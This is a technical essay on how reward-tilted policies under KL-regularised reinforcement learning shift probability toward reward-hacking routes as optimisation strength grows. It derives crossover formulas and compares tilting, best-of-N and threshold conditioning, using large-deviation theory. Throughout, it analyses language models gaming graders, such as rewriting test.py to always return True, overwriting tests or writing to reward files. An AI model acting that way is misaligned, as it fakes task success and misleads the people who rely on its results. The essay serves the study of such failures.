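# Phase transitions in reward-tilted distributions as optimisation strength increases

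## What it means to optimise a policy harder against a reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for improving a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests, another language model, or a reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer). Graders make mistakes, so a high score can come from good work or from a grading error, which researchers call reward hacking. As optimisation gets stronger, the proportion of high scores that come from grading errors can change, and under some conditions it may change abruptly, much as a material changes phase at a certain temperature.

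*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the problem in a small environment built around an arithmetic game. The model must combine a list of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It is supposed to write its expression in solution.py, but it can also edit test.py, which contains the function that checks the answer. It can pass by finding a valid expression or by rewriting the check so that it always returns True. In one series of experiments, the models first learned to imitate 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. All the models began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. In the susceptible models, the rate started to climb within 100 training steps, and it peaked at 80 to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, despite the same initial training.

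A policy is the probability distribution over responses that a model produces for a prompt. The reference policy is the policy before optimisation, from which departures are measured. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure. In *Countdown-Code*, both can be computed exactly. The proxy reward is 1 when test.py returns True, and the true reward is 1 when the expression reaches the target under the rules. Khalifa and colleagues keep the true reward out of training and count a response as hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The true reward is seldom so easy to compute. For graders with a continuous score, such as reward models, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error term.

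A route is a class of responses that reach high proxy reward in the same way. In the example above, finding a valid expression is the genuine route and disabling the check is the error route. A response can do both, in which case it is not hacking by the definition of hacking above, because its true reward is 1.

### The objective and its optimum

To limit the damage from grading errors, the usual training objective charges the policy for moving away from the reference. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is

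KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over responses y and natural logarithms give a result in nats. A policy that always gives one particular response, which the reference gives one time in a thousand, has a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. A policy that gives a response the reference never gives has an infinite divergence. With r(y) for the proxy reward, the objective is

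J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

with the expectation taken over responses from π. The penalty coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out what happens without the penalty: the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie, and it does this even when the reward is perfect.

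With the penalty the optimum has a closed form, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives line by line. Write λ = 1/β for the optimisation strength and put both terms of the objective under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(λ r(y)))].

The denominator π₀(y) exp(λ r(y)) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

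π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z.

Substituting gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique optimum. This reward-tilted distribution is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(λ × proxy reward) and then renormalised. At λ = 0 it equals the reference policy.

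Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace this result to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. (They write β for the inverse temperature, here called λ; notation for it varies across the literature.) *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that it covers both human-preference rewards and automatically checked ones, since only the origin of r differs. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, state explicitly that the optimum puts no probability on responses outside the reference policy's support, so tilting can make a rare exploit common but cannot introduce one that has zero probability under the reference policy.

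### A three-response example

As an invented example, suppose a coding model has only three possible responses to a prompt. A failed attempt has reference probability 89.9% and proxy reward 0. An honest solution has probability 10%, and its reward is 0.8 because it fails some badly written tests. Overwriting the tests has probability 0.1% and reward 1.

| λ | Failed attempt | Honest solution | Overwritten tests | Mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
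|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 13.8% | 83.9% | 2.3% | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.87 | 3.3 |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 19.9% | 80.1% | 0.96 | 5.5 |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.99 | 6.6 |

Up to λ = 10, optimisation works as its designers intend, moving probability from the failed attempts almost entirely to the honest solution. Beyond that, the honest solution becomes less likely, although its reward has not changed, because each further unit of λ multiplies the odds of overwriting against solving by about 1.22. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it does not reveal the reversal. The crossover, the strength at which the two routes are equally likely, is between λ = 20 and λ = 30, and the next section gives a short formula for it.

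The example assumes that overwriting scores slightly more than honest work, which may not be true in practice. In an experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the problem statement mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code, and the model can write that function itself. The reward is 3.0 if either the real tests pass or the model's own run_tests() finishes without an error, plus 0.5 for code that compiles, so both routes have the same maximum reward. If both routes had equal rewards in the three-response example, overwriting would remain about 1% of the passing responses at every λ, because the tilt would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

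If the reference policy never solves a problem, overwriting is the only way to score, and a tilt with a reward of 1 and λ = 10 raises its share from 0.1% to 96%. But when correct solutions and overwriting earn equal rewards, a tilt cannot shift probability from one to the other. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models abandon correct solutions in favour of cheating, even though their test result also scores the two routes alike. Unless a formatting bonus in their training reward separated the routes, which is possible in principle, a tilt of a fixed reference policy, applied prompt by prompt, does not produce that behaviour.

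### Other ways of applying strength

The simplest alternative to lowering β as a way to optimise harder is best-of-N sampling, which requires no training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting distribution. If no two distinct responses have the same reward, the probability of selecting y is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability under the reference policy of a reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) is the probability of a strictly lower one.

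Beirami and colleagues prove that log N − (N−1)/N, which earlier papers had given as the exact KL divergence of this policy, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is often a reasonable assumption for long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models.

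Best-of-N uses only the ranking of rewards. In the three-response example, it selects the response that overwrites the tests whenever that response is among the draws, which happens half the time at N = 693. At that N, the bound on the divergence is 5.5 nats and the true value is 3.9. Best-of-N would make the same selection if the response's reward were 0.81 instead of 1, whereas a tilt depends on how far that reward exceeds the others. The two methods can still produce similar distributions. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution asymptotically under simplifying assumptions, though it does not generally match it at finite N. They also describe soft best-of-N, which selects among the N draws at random with weights exp(λ r) and whose divergence from the exact tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

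The same weights can be used to compute a tilt from stored samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 responses per prompt and finds that the gold reward (the score of a separate model that stands in for true reward) follows the same scaling law under tilting as under best-of-N. However, the method can miss rare exploits. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million will almost certainly be missing from 8,192 samples, and reweighting cannot add it. Shu and colleagues show that the best policy confined to a stored sample falls short of the optimum by exactly β log(1/q), where q is the probability that the tilted distribution gives to the sampled responses.

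Another model of optimisation is threshold conditioning, which keeps every response whose proxy reward is at least t, discards the rest, and leaves the relative probabilities of the kept responses unchanged. Kwa and colleagues use it alongside the KL penalty, and suggest that it could describe an agent that takes any acceptable action at random. A higher t means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p), where p is the probability that a response from the reference policy has a reward of at least t. In the three-response example, honest solutions make up 99% of the kept responses for any t above 0 and up to 0.8, but none of them for t just above 0.8. This jump is real but uninteresting, because it comes from having only three reward levels.

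The last way to optimise harder is easy to overlook because β never changes. Many training schemes replace the reference policy with the current policy after each round of optimisation, then measure the penalty from this new reference. If every round reaches its optimum and the reward stays fixed, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). After m rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(m r(y)/β), which is equivalent to tilting the original reference once at β/m. In the table, overwriting is at 6.9% after one round at β = 0.1 and 80.1% after three. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) calls this accumulated tilting and identifies it as a path to reward hacking in image-generating models.

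Real training rounds depart from this ideal. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same equivalence and test it on a summarisation task. Resetting the reference gave a higher gold reward than any constant β. Lowering β in step with the resets, so that the ideal optimum was the same in each round, did better than a constant β but worse than resetting. They attribute the advantage of resetting to its steering training towards flatter optima, where the reward model is more accurate. The reward may also change between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the common practice of collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model each time. The exponent then contains a sum of different rewards, and an error that appears in only one of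 them is added only once.

Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers now drop the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. Formally, this makes λ infinite, but a finite training run stops short of that limit. The nominal β therefore doesn't indicate how hard the training has optimised the policy, and only measurement can show whether the trained policy resembles any tilted distribution.

### Two questions about sudden hacking

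In the three-response example, the favoured route changes gradually as λ rises. The share of overwritten tests climbs smoothly from 7% at λ = 10 to 97% at λ = 40. An abrupt switch needs something that grows with the size of the system, such as the length of the response. Rate functions, which measure how fast unlikely averages become less likely as size increases, give the conditions for such a switch.

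When hacking suddenly appears in training, the cause may be such a switch, or it may be that the policy discovered an exploit late. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, so an exploit may go unused until the policy happens to sample it a few times, and then spread quickly. Some of the most suggestive evidence is hard to interpret, because a low initial rate of hacking would delay both the crossover of a tilted distribution and the first chance discovery. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models without the tainted examples, only two learned to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of the training set-up, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

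## Calculating when one route to high reward overtakes another

In the three-response example, each route was a single response. A real model can produce a vast number of different responses, so the calculation has to work on groups of them. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) group the responses of agents that choose the next step of a task. A parser assigns every valid response to one of a few classes, such as the eight safety tests that the agent could run next. Song and Zhu sample the agent 4,096 times from the same starting point, use each class's share of the samples as its probability, and then apply the tilt to the classes.

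The same procedure works for routes. Let p be the total reference probability of the responses in a route, and suppose for now that they all have the same proxy reward r. The tilt multiplies each of them by exp(λr), so the weight of the whole route is p exp(λr), and its logarithm is

log p + λr.

Plotted against λ, a route's unnormalised log probability, log p + λr, is a straight line that starts at log p and has slope r. At any given λ, the route with the highest line is the most likely. A rare exploit starts far below the others and can overtake them only if its line is steeper.

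Sorting responses into routes usually requires a judge, because the proxy reward cannot distinguish good work from a grading error. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a check on 2,300 attempts that passed a verifier. A judge counted an attempt as hacked if the agent had edited the tests, written to the reward file, copied the reference solution or fetched an answer from outside the environment. It found 17 such attempts, pooled over runs with and without best-of-N, and no best-of-N setting differed significantly from its baseline. The ratio of genuine to hacked passes was therefore about 134 to 1. For two routes, the calculation requires only this ratio and the difference in reward.

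### Two routes

Write G for the genuine route and H for the error route. Their lines meet where log p_G + λr_G = log p_H + λr_H, which gives the crossover

λ* = log(p_G/p_H) / (r_H − r_G).

In the three-response example, the honest solution is 100 times as likely as overwriting the tests and scores 0.2 less, so λ* = 4.61/0.2 = 23.

The same two lines give the width of the switch. The log-odds of H against G are (λ − λ*)(r_H − r_G). H has 10% of the two routes' combined probability when the log-odds are −log 9, and 90% when they are +log 9. Moving from one to the other takes a change in λ of

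2 log 9 / (r_H − r_G) = 4.39 / (r_H − r_G),

or 22 in the three-response example. The width depends only on the reward gap, whereas the position also depends on how rare the exploit is. If overwriting were 1,000 times rarer, the crossover would move from 23 to 58 and the width would still be 22. Relative to λ*, the width is 4.39/log(p_G/p_H), so it would shrink from 95% of λ* to 38%. A rarer exploit switches later and, on this relative scale, more sharply. For the width itself to shrink, the reward gap has to grow, as it can when rewards add up over a larger system.

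Li and Liu (2026) use the same log-odds formula in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* to explain why training can seem to change behaviour suddenly. A rare behaviour overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds its initial disadvantage in log-probability.

According to the formula, the exploit overtakes the genuine route at a positive λ only when it is initially rarer and better rewarded. If the exploit is initially more common and better rewarded, it is already more probable at λ = 0, and increasing λ widens the gap. If it is initially rarer and worse rewarded, it remains less probable at every positive λ.

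Misjudging p_H by a factor of ten moves the crossover λ* by only 2.3/(r_H − r_G), because λ* depends on the logarithm of p_H, but halving the estimated reward gap doubles λ*. If the grader has a known maximum score, the crossover has a calculable lower bound even for an exploit that never appears in the samples. If the exploit is absent from 8,192 independent samples, its probability is below about 0.037% with 95% confidence. If the genuine route has probability 10% and the exploit can score at most 2 more, the crossover then cannot come before λ = 2.8. The samples don't set an upper limit on the crossover, since the exploit may be far rarer or may not exist.

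### Three routes

Most responses to a hard prompt are neither good solutions nor exploits. Suppose that ordinary responses have reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, genuine solutions have probability 0.1 and reward 1, and an exploit has probability 10⁻⁷ and reward 3. The genuine route overtakes the ordinary one at λ = log(9)/1 = 2.2. The exploit overtakes the genuine route at λ = log(10⁶)/2 = 6.9, and this transition has a width of 4.39/2 = 2.2.

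| λ | Ordinary | Genuine | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 92.4% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 84.4% | 13.7% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 45.2% | 54.4% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A developer who tried β = 0.2 and then β = 0.1 would see the exploit rise from 2% of responses to almost all of them, even though its share changes smoothly with β.

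The genuine share peaks near λ = 5.1, well before the crossover. *BRAT* (2026) shows that as λ increases, a response's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability multiplied by the difference between the response's reward and the current mean reward. Genuine solutions score 1, so their share grows until the mean reaches 1 and then shrinks. Because the exploit scores 3, an exploit share of about 2.5% is enough to raise the mean above 1.

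In some cases the genuine route does not lead at any λ. If we plot each route as a point with its reward on the horizontal axis and log p on the vertical axis, the slope of the line joining two points is minus their crossover strength. The genuine route leads over some range of λ only if the line from genuine to exploit is steeper than the line from ordinary to genuine, which means that the genuine point lies above the straight line from ordinary to exploit. Here the slopes are −6.9 and −2.2 respectively, so the condition holds.

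With the exploit and the rewards unchanged, the genuine route leads at some λ only if its probability under the reference policy is at least about 0.46%. If the reference policy solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, the slopes are −6.9 and −4.6, and the condition fails. The exploit overtakes the genuine route at λ = 4.6, while both are still uncommon, and overtakes the ordinary route at λ = 5.4. The genuine share never gets much above 10%. A stronger tilt can therefore take the model from mostly failing to mostly cheating on problems the reference policy rarely solves, without a stage where most responses are genuine solutions.

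The slopes also explain a numerical example with five outputs in Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The three outputs that matter most at high strength are:

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.1 |

Wahi tilts the distribution up to λ = 20 and finds that true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. According to the crossover formula, d overtakes c at λ = 12.7 and e overtakes d at λ = 24.3. Wahi's range therefore ends before e overtakes d, the milder exploit, and a stronger tilt would lower true reward towards 0.1. An error route that contains several exploits with different rewards is better treated as several routes.

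The calculation also applies to each prompt separately. If p_G/p_H varied a hundredfold between prompts in the main example, their crossovers would be spread over 2.3 units of λ, slightly more than the width of a single switch. The switch would therefore look more gradual in an average over prompts than it is for any single prompt.

### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the two-response formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* while studying a different question, why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. They argue that the objective itself often has an optimum concentrated on one kind of answer (a mode).

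They start by showing how strongly a weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. If two responses have equal reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better-scoring response is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely at the optimum, a factor of more than 10⁴³. For reward hacking, this result gives the smallest reward gap that lets an exploit win, β log(p_G/p_H). With β = 0.001 and odds of a million to one against the exploit, that gap is 0.014. A small scoring bonus could therefore make such an exploit dominate the optimum, although a finite training run might never find it.

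GX-Chen and colleagues also test the crossover formula in a small simulation. Two high-reward modes have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and their representative responses have log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the preference will flip at β = 0.25/1.9 = 0.132, and in the simulation it flips between 0.15 and 0.10. The probabilities shift gradually as the ranking changes. By the formula, the rarer response's share of the pair's combined probability rises from 44% to 65% between those two settings and does not reach 90% until β is about 0.06.

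With equal rewards, the two lines are parallel and never cross. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training image generators, treats this as a defect because a good but rare image stays rare. The same property protects against exploits that start out rare. Resetting the reference policy between rounds doesn't remove this protection, provided each round reaches its optimum.

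Actual training can differ from this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses gradient ascent on expected reward alone. Its equation implies that the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes extends its lead as long as worse outcomes still have some probability.

To restore variety, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of rare responses that score above a chosen threshold, by exactly enough to make all responses above the threshold equally likely at the optimum. With an imperfect grader, rare exploits that score above the threshold would no longer be kept unlikely by their rarity. Each would become as likely as any single genuine response above the threshold, and the shares of the two routes would depend on how many distinct responses each contains.

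### When the penalty is not the one in the formula

All these results assume the divergence KL(π‖π₀). GX-Chen and colleagues also solve the problem with the arguments reversed, KL(π₀‖π), known as the forward divergence. The optimum is then

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

This formula gives a very different answer for the three-route example. The exploit and the genuine route become equally likely at β = 2.5, or λ = 0.4, when each has 12.5% of the probability and ordinary responses have 75%. The exploit takes more than half of the probability once λ passes 0.7, and the genuine route's share never exceeds about 14%. The exploit's rarity hardly limits its growth because the forward divergence weights each response by its reference probability, so making a very rare response more likely adds almost nothing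 to the divergence by itself.

Training code may not implement the intended divergence penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, may estimate the forward divergence by accident. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares common ways of coding the penalty and finds that most, including GRPO's, give a biased gradient. In one variant, the penalty's expected gradient is zero, so β has no effect on average. GRPO applies its penalty token by token to sampled text, so the forward-divergence figures above do not transfer to it directly. Even so, a β taken from a configuration file belongs in the crossover formula only if the code implements the intended penalty.

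### Rewards that vary within a route

Real routes contain responses with different scores. The weight of a route is then p E[exp(λr)], with the expectation taken over reference responses in that route, and the quantity to compare becomes

log p + log E[exp(λr)].

This curve replaces the straight line. Its slope at any λ is the route's mean reward under the tilt. That mean rises with λ because the tilt puts more weight on the route's higher-reward responses.

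Replacing the expectation with λ times the average reward can predict a crossover that doesn't exist. Suppose 10% of responses are genuine solutions and 0.1% overwrite the tests. Four in five genuine solutions pass and score 1, the rest fail and score 0, and overwriting always scores 1. The average rewards are 0.8 and 1, which would put the crossover at λ ≈ 23, as in the three-response example. But the tilt can concentrate on the genuine solutions that pass, which remain 80 times as likely as overwriting at every λ, so overwriting never takes over. The crossover at λ ≈ 23 would be correct if the grader were random and gave every genuine solution the same 80% chance of passing, since the objective then uses each response's expected reward.

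The error route can also overtake the other route despite a lower average score if its scores vary more. If the scores in each route are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then log E[exp(λr)] = λμ + λ²σ²/2, so at high λ the variance matters more than the mean.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher mean scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance.

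Suppose half of the responses are correct, with mean score 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect half have mean score 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Tilting first reduces the share of incorrect responses from 50% to 33%, at λ = 1.4. The share then rises, returning to 50% at λ = 2.9 and reaching 90% at λ = 4.4.

The point where one route overtakes another is hard to estimate from samples. One can average exp(λr) over the stored responses in each route, using the same weights as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. But at λ = 2.9, the tilted scores of the incorrect answers centre on 4.9, a level that only about one in 12,000 incorrect answers reaches before tilting. A few thousand samples would mostly miss the responses that determine the result. Fitting a normal distribution fills this gap in the data, but the estimate then depends on an assumed shape for the tail.

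### The same calculation for best-of-N

Because best-of-N uses only the ranking of rewards, an exploit that outscores every other response wins whenever it is drawn. If its reference probability is p, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this probability is 10% at N = 0.105/p and 90% at N = 2.30/p, so the switch covers a 22-fold range of N whatever the value of p. In the three-route example, genuine solutions become the most likely selection at N = 7. The probability of selecting the exploit reaches 10% at about 1.1 million draws, 50% at 6.9 million and 90% at 23 million.

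Cutting the exploit's reward from 3 to 1.2 would leave these numbers unchanged but move the crossover under tilting from 6.9 to 69. In Wahi's five-output example, best-of-N raises true reward to a peak of about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.1 as the top-scoring output is selected more often. At N = 138, that output is selected half the time.

In the three-route example, tilting and best-of-N produce nearly the same mixture at their respective crossovers, half genuine and half exploit, about 8.5 nats from the reference policy. The usual upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N gives 14.8 nats at that point. A graph with this bound on its horizontal axis would therefore make best-of-N appear to reach the crossover at a much larger divergence than tilting.

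When scores vary within each route, best-of-N becomes a contest between the highest correct score and the highest incorrect one. Yano and colleagues show that going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer beats a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large N, only the upper tails matter. For normally distributed scores in which correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger spread, they estimate that the incorrect maximum catches up at

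N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. In the illustration with standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, N* is about 260. The formula leaves out the proportion of correct answers, which has only a secondary effect when N is very large. It is also sensitive to the measured spreads: if the incorrect answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.3, N* would be about 270,000.

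## When the switch is an abrupt phase transition and when it is gradual

With a finite set of responses and a bounded reward, a tilt never produces a true jump. The normalising constant Z is a finite sum of exponentials in λ with positive weights, so it is smooth and never zero. Each route's probability is a smooth function divided by Z, so it is smooth too. The reward's range also limits how fast that probability can change, because the reward gap that sets the width of a switch cannot exceed that range. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, taking the error route from 10% to 90% of responses needs at least 4.39 units of λ, whatever the size of the model. The switch can still look like a jump if only a few settings of β are tried, as in the three-route example.

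Physicists faced the same difficulty. Gibbs defined a phase transition as a point where a system's thermodynamic functions stop being analytic (roughly, smooth). *Partition function zeros at first-order phase transitions* recounts that this definition was puzzling at first, because real systems are finite and their functions are smooth everywhere. Lee and Yang resolved the puzzle by letting the control parameter take complex values. Blythe and Evans (2003) explain in *The Lee-Yang theory of equilibrium and nonequilibrium phase transitions* that the normalising constant of a finite system has zeros only away from the physically meaningful values of that parameter. A transition can occur only where those zeros approach a real value as the system grows.

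For two routes with fixed rewards, Z is zero where exp[(λ − λ*)(r_H − r_G)] = −1. The nearest zeros are at a distance π/(r_H − r_G) from the crossover λ*, which is 15.7 for honest solutions and overwritten tests in the three-response example. This distance shrinks to zero only if the reward gap grows without limit, as it can when a response has many parts whose scores add up.

### Rate functions and what a tilt does to them

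Suppose that a response has n parts, such as the steps of a task, and that the proxy reward is the sum of their scores. Let x be the average score per part, so that the total reward is nx. In many such systems, the probability of an average near x falls exponentially with n:

P(average ≈ x) ≈ exp(−n I(x)).

This is the large-deviation principle, and I(x) is the rate function. More exactly, −(1/n) log P tends to I(x) as n grows. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2009) starts with fair coin tosses, where the rate function for a fraction x of heads is log 2 + x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x). At x = 0.8 the rate is 0.193. For 100 tosses, the approximation puts the probability of 80 heads at about one in 230 million, whereas the exact value is about one in 2.4 billion. The two differ because the rate function gives only the exponential part of the decline. It omits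 slower factors, which matter less on a logarithmic scale as n grows.

For independent parts with the same distribution, the rate I(x) is also the smallest KL divergence from the reference, per part, of any distribution with mean x. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) derives Cramér's theorem in this form.

Tilting multiplies the probability of an average x by exp(nλx), so its weight becomes exp(n[λx − I(x)]). When n is large, the x that maximises λx − I(x) takes almost all the probability, and the logarithm of the normalising constant, per part, tends to

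ψ(λ) = max over x of [λx − I(x)].

This operation is the Legendre–Fenchel transform. Geometrically, it raises a line of slope λ from below until the line touches the graph of I. The horizontal coordinate of the point of contact is the average reward after tilting. If the graph is strictly convex, this point moves right as λ increases, and the average reward rises without a jump.

The Gärtner–Ellis theorem gives the reverse transform. If ψ exists and is differentiable everywhere, then I(x) is the maximum over λ of λx − ψ(λ). For independent, identically distributed parts, ψ(λ) is the logarithm of E[exp(λ × score)] for one part. If the tails of the score are light enough for this to be finite, ψ is smooth, so adding more such parts never creates a jump.

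Threshold conditioning on an average of at least t also leads to the tilted distribution in this simple case. By the Gibbs conditioning principle, as n grows, any fixed number of parts in the kept responses behave like independent draws from the tilted distribution with mean t. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) states the main conditions, which are that the set of distributions meeting the constraint must be convex and that only one of them may be closest to the reference in KL divergence.

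When several distributions are equally close, the limit is a mixture of them. Grendar, in *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced*, gives this result for parts with finitely many possible values, where each of the closest distributions gets equal weight. The weights are not always equal, as the Gaussian example below shows.

Best-of-N agrees with the other two methods under similar conditions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) treats a response as m independent tokens whose rewards add up. It compares best-of-N at N = exp(mδ) with the best policy that has at most δ nats of KL divergence per token, and proves that the per-token divergence between the two tends to zero as m grows. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the proof to text in which each token depends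 on a fixed number of earlier ones.

### Rate functions with a dent

This agreement depends on the shape of the rate function. Touchette gives an example, due to Ioffe, in which one coin toss adds either +1 or −1 to the average of n independent, normally distributed scores. The average settles near −1 or +1, and the rate function is the lower of two parabolas, with a hump between them. A line of slope λ raised from below touches the left parabola when λ is negative and the right one when λ is positive, but never touches the hump. As λ passes zero, the tilted average jumps from −1 to +1.

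In general, a tilt reaches only those averages where the rate function coincides with its convex hull, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. Wherever the hull passes under a hump in the rate function as a straight segment, ψ has a kink at the value of λ equal to the segment's slope, and the tilted average jumps from one end of the segment to the other. Transforming ψ back gives the hull rather than the original function, so the height of the hump can't be recovered from ψ.

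Physicists call tilting the canonical ensemble, which fixes a system's temperature, and conditioning the microcanonical ensemble, which fixes its energy. The two can give different answers even for large systems, although many physicists long assumed that they always agree. Touchette, Ellis and Turkington explain why in *An Introduction to the Thermodynamic and Macrostate Levels of Nonequivalent Ensembles*. The canonical ensemble skips every energy at which the entropy (a rate function with its sign reversed) lies below its concave hull, and any such gap implies a first-order transition. The microcanonical ensemble can still reach the skipped energies. Touchette adds that in many-particle systems such a gap requires long-range interaction, though long-range interaction does not guarantee one.

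### A worked example with two Gaussian routes

Suppose that a response takes either the genuine route or the error route and keeps to it throughout. The scores of the parts are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Their standard deviation is 1 on the genuine route and 2 on the error route. The reference policy takes the error route with probability exp(−1.5n), as it would if the exploit had to succeed separately in every part, with a 22% chance each time. The two rates are then

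genuine: x²/2
error: 1.5 + x²/8.

The rate function of the whole system is the lower of the two curves at each x. The curves cross at x = 2, where both equal 2. High averages come mainly from genuine responses below that point and mainly from errors above it. Neither tilting nor thresholding can change this division, because both keep the reference distribution within each reward level, as Song and Zhu show for the tilted optimum. The two methods differ in which reward levels they favour.

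Under a tilt of strength λ, the maximum of λx − I(x) is λ²/2 for the genuine route, at x = λ, and 2λ² − 1.5 for the error route, at x = 4λ. The two maxima are equal at λ = 1. As λ passes 1, the responses switch from almost all genuine, with an average reward of 1, to almost all exploiting the grader, with an average of 4. No single-route state with an average between 1 and 4 is optimal at any λ. The total reward gap at the crossover is 3n, so the share of responses that exploit the grader rises from 10% to 90% as λ increases by about 1.46/n.

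Under threshold conditioning, the kept responses cluster just above t, because higher averages are exponentially rarer. The average reward therefore rises with t as t passes 2, and a graph of reward shows at most a change in how steeply the difficulty of reaching it increases. But the kept responses switch from almost all genuine to almost all errors.

At exactly t = 2, the rate function has the same value for both routes, and the kept responses are a mixture of the two. The mixture's weights depend on the slower factors that the rate function leaves out. For large n, the slower factor in a normal tail probability is inversely proportional to the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations. That distance is twice as large on the genuine route as on the error route, so the mixture tends to one-third genuine responses and two-thirds errors.

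Best-of-N behaves like the threshold rather than the tilt. With N = exp(nc) draws, it typically reaches the average reward x at which I(x) = c, and its route switches at N = exp(2n). At the switch, best-of-N has an average reward of 2, while the best policy with the same KL divergence (2 nats per part) has an average reward of 2.5. The divergence between the two policies stays near 0.5 nats per part as n grows. The equivalence theorems of Yang and colleagues and of Balasundaram and Rameshwar do not apply here, because their assumptions exclude a single choice of route that applies to the whole response.

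### What a KL target does to the switch

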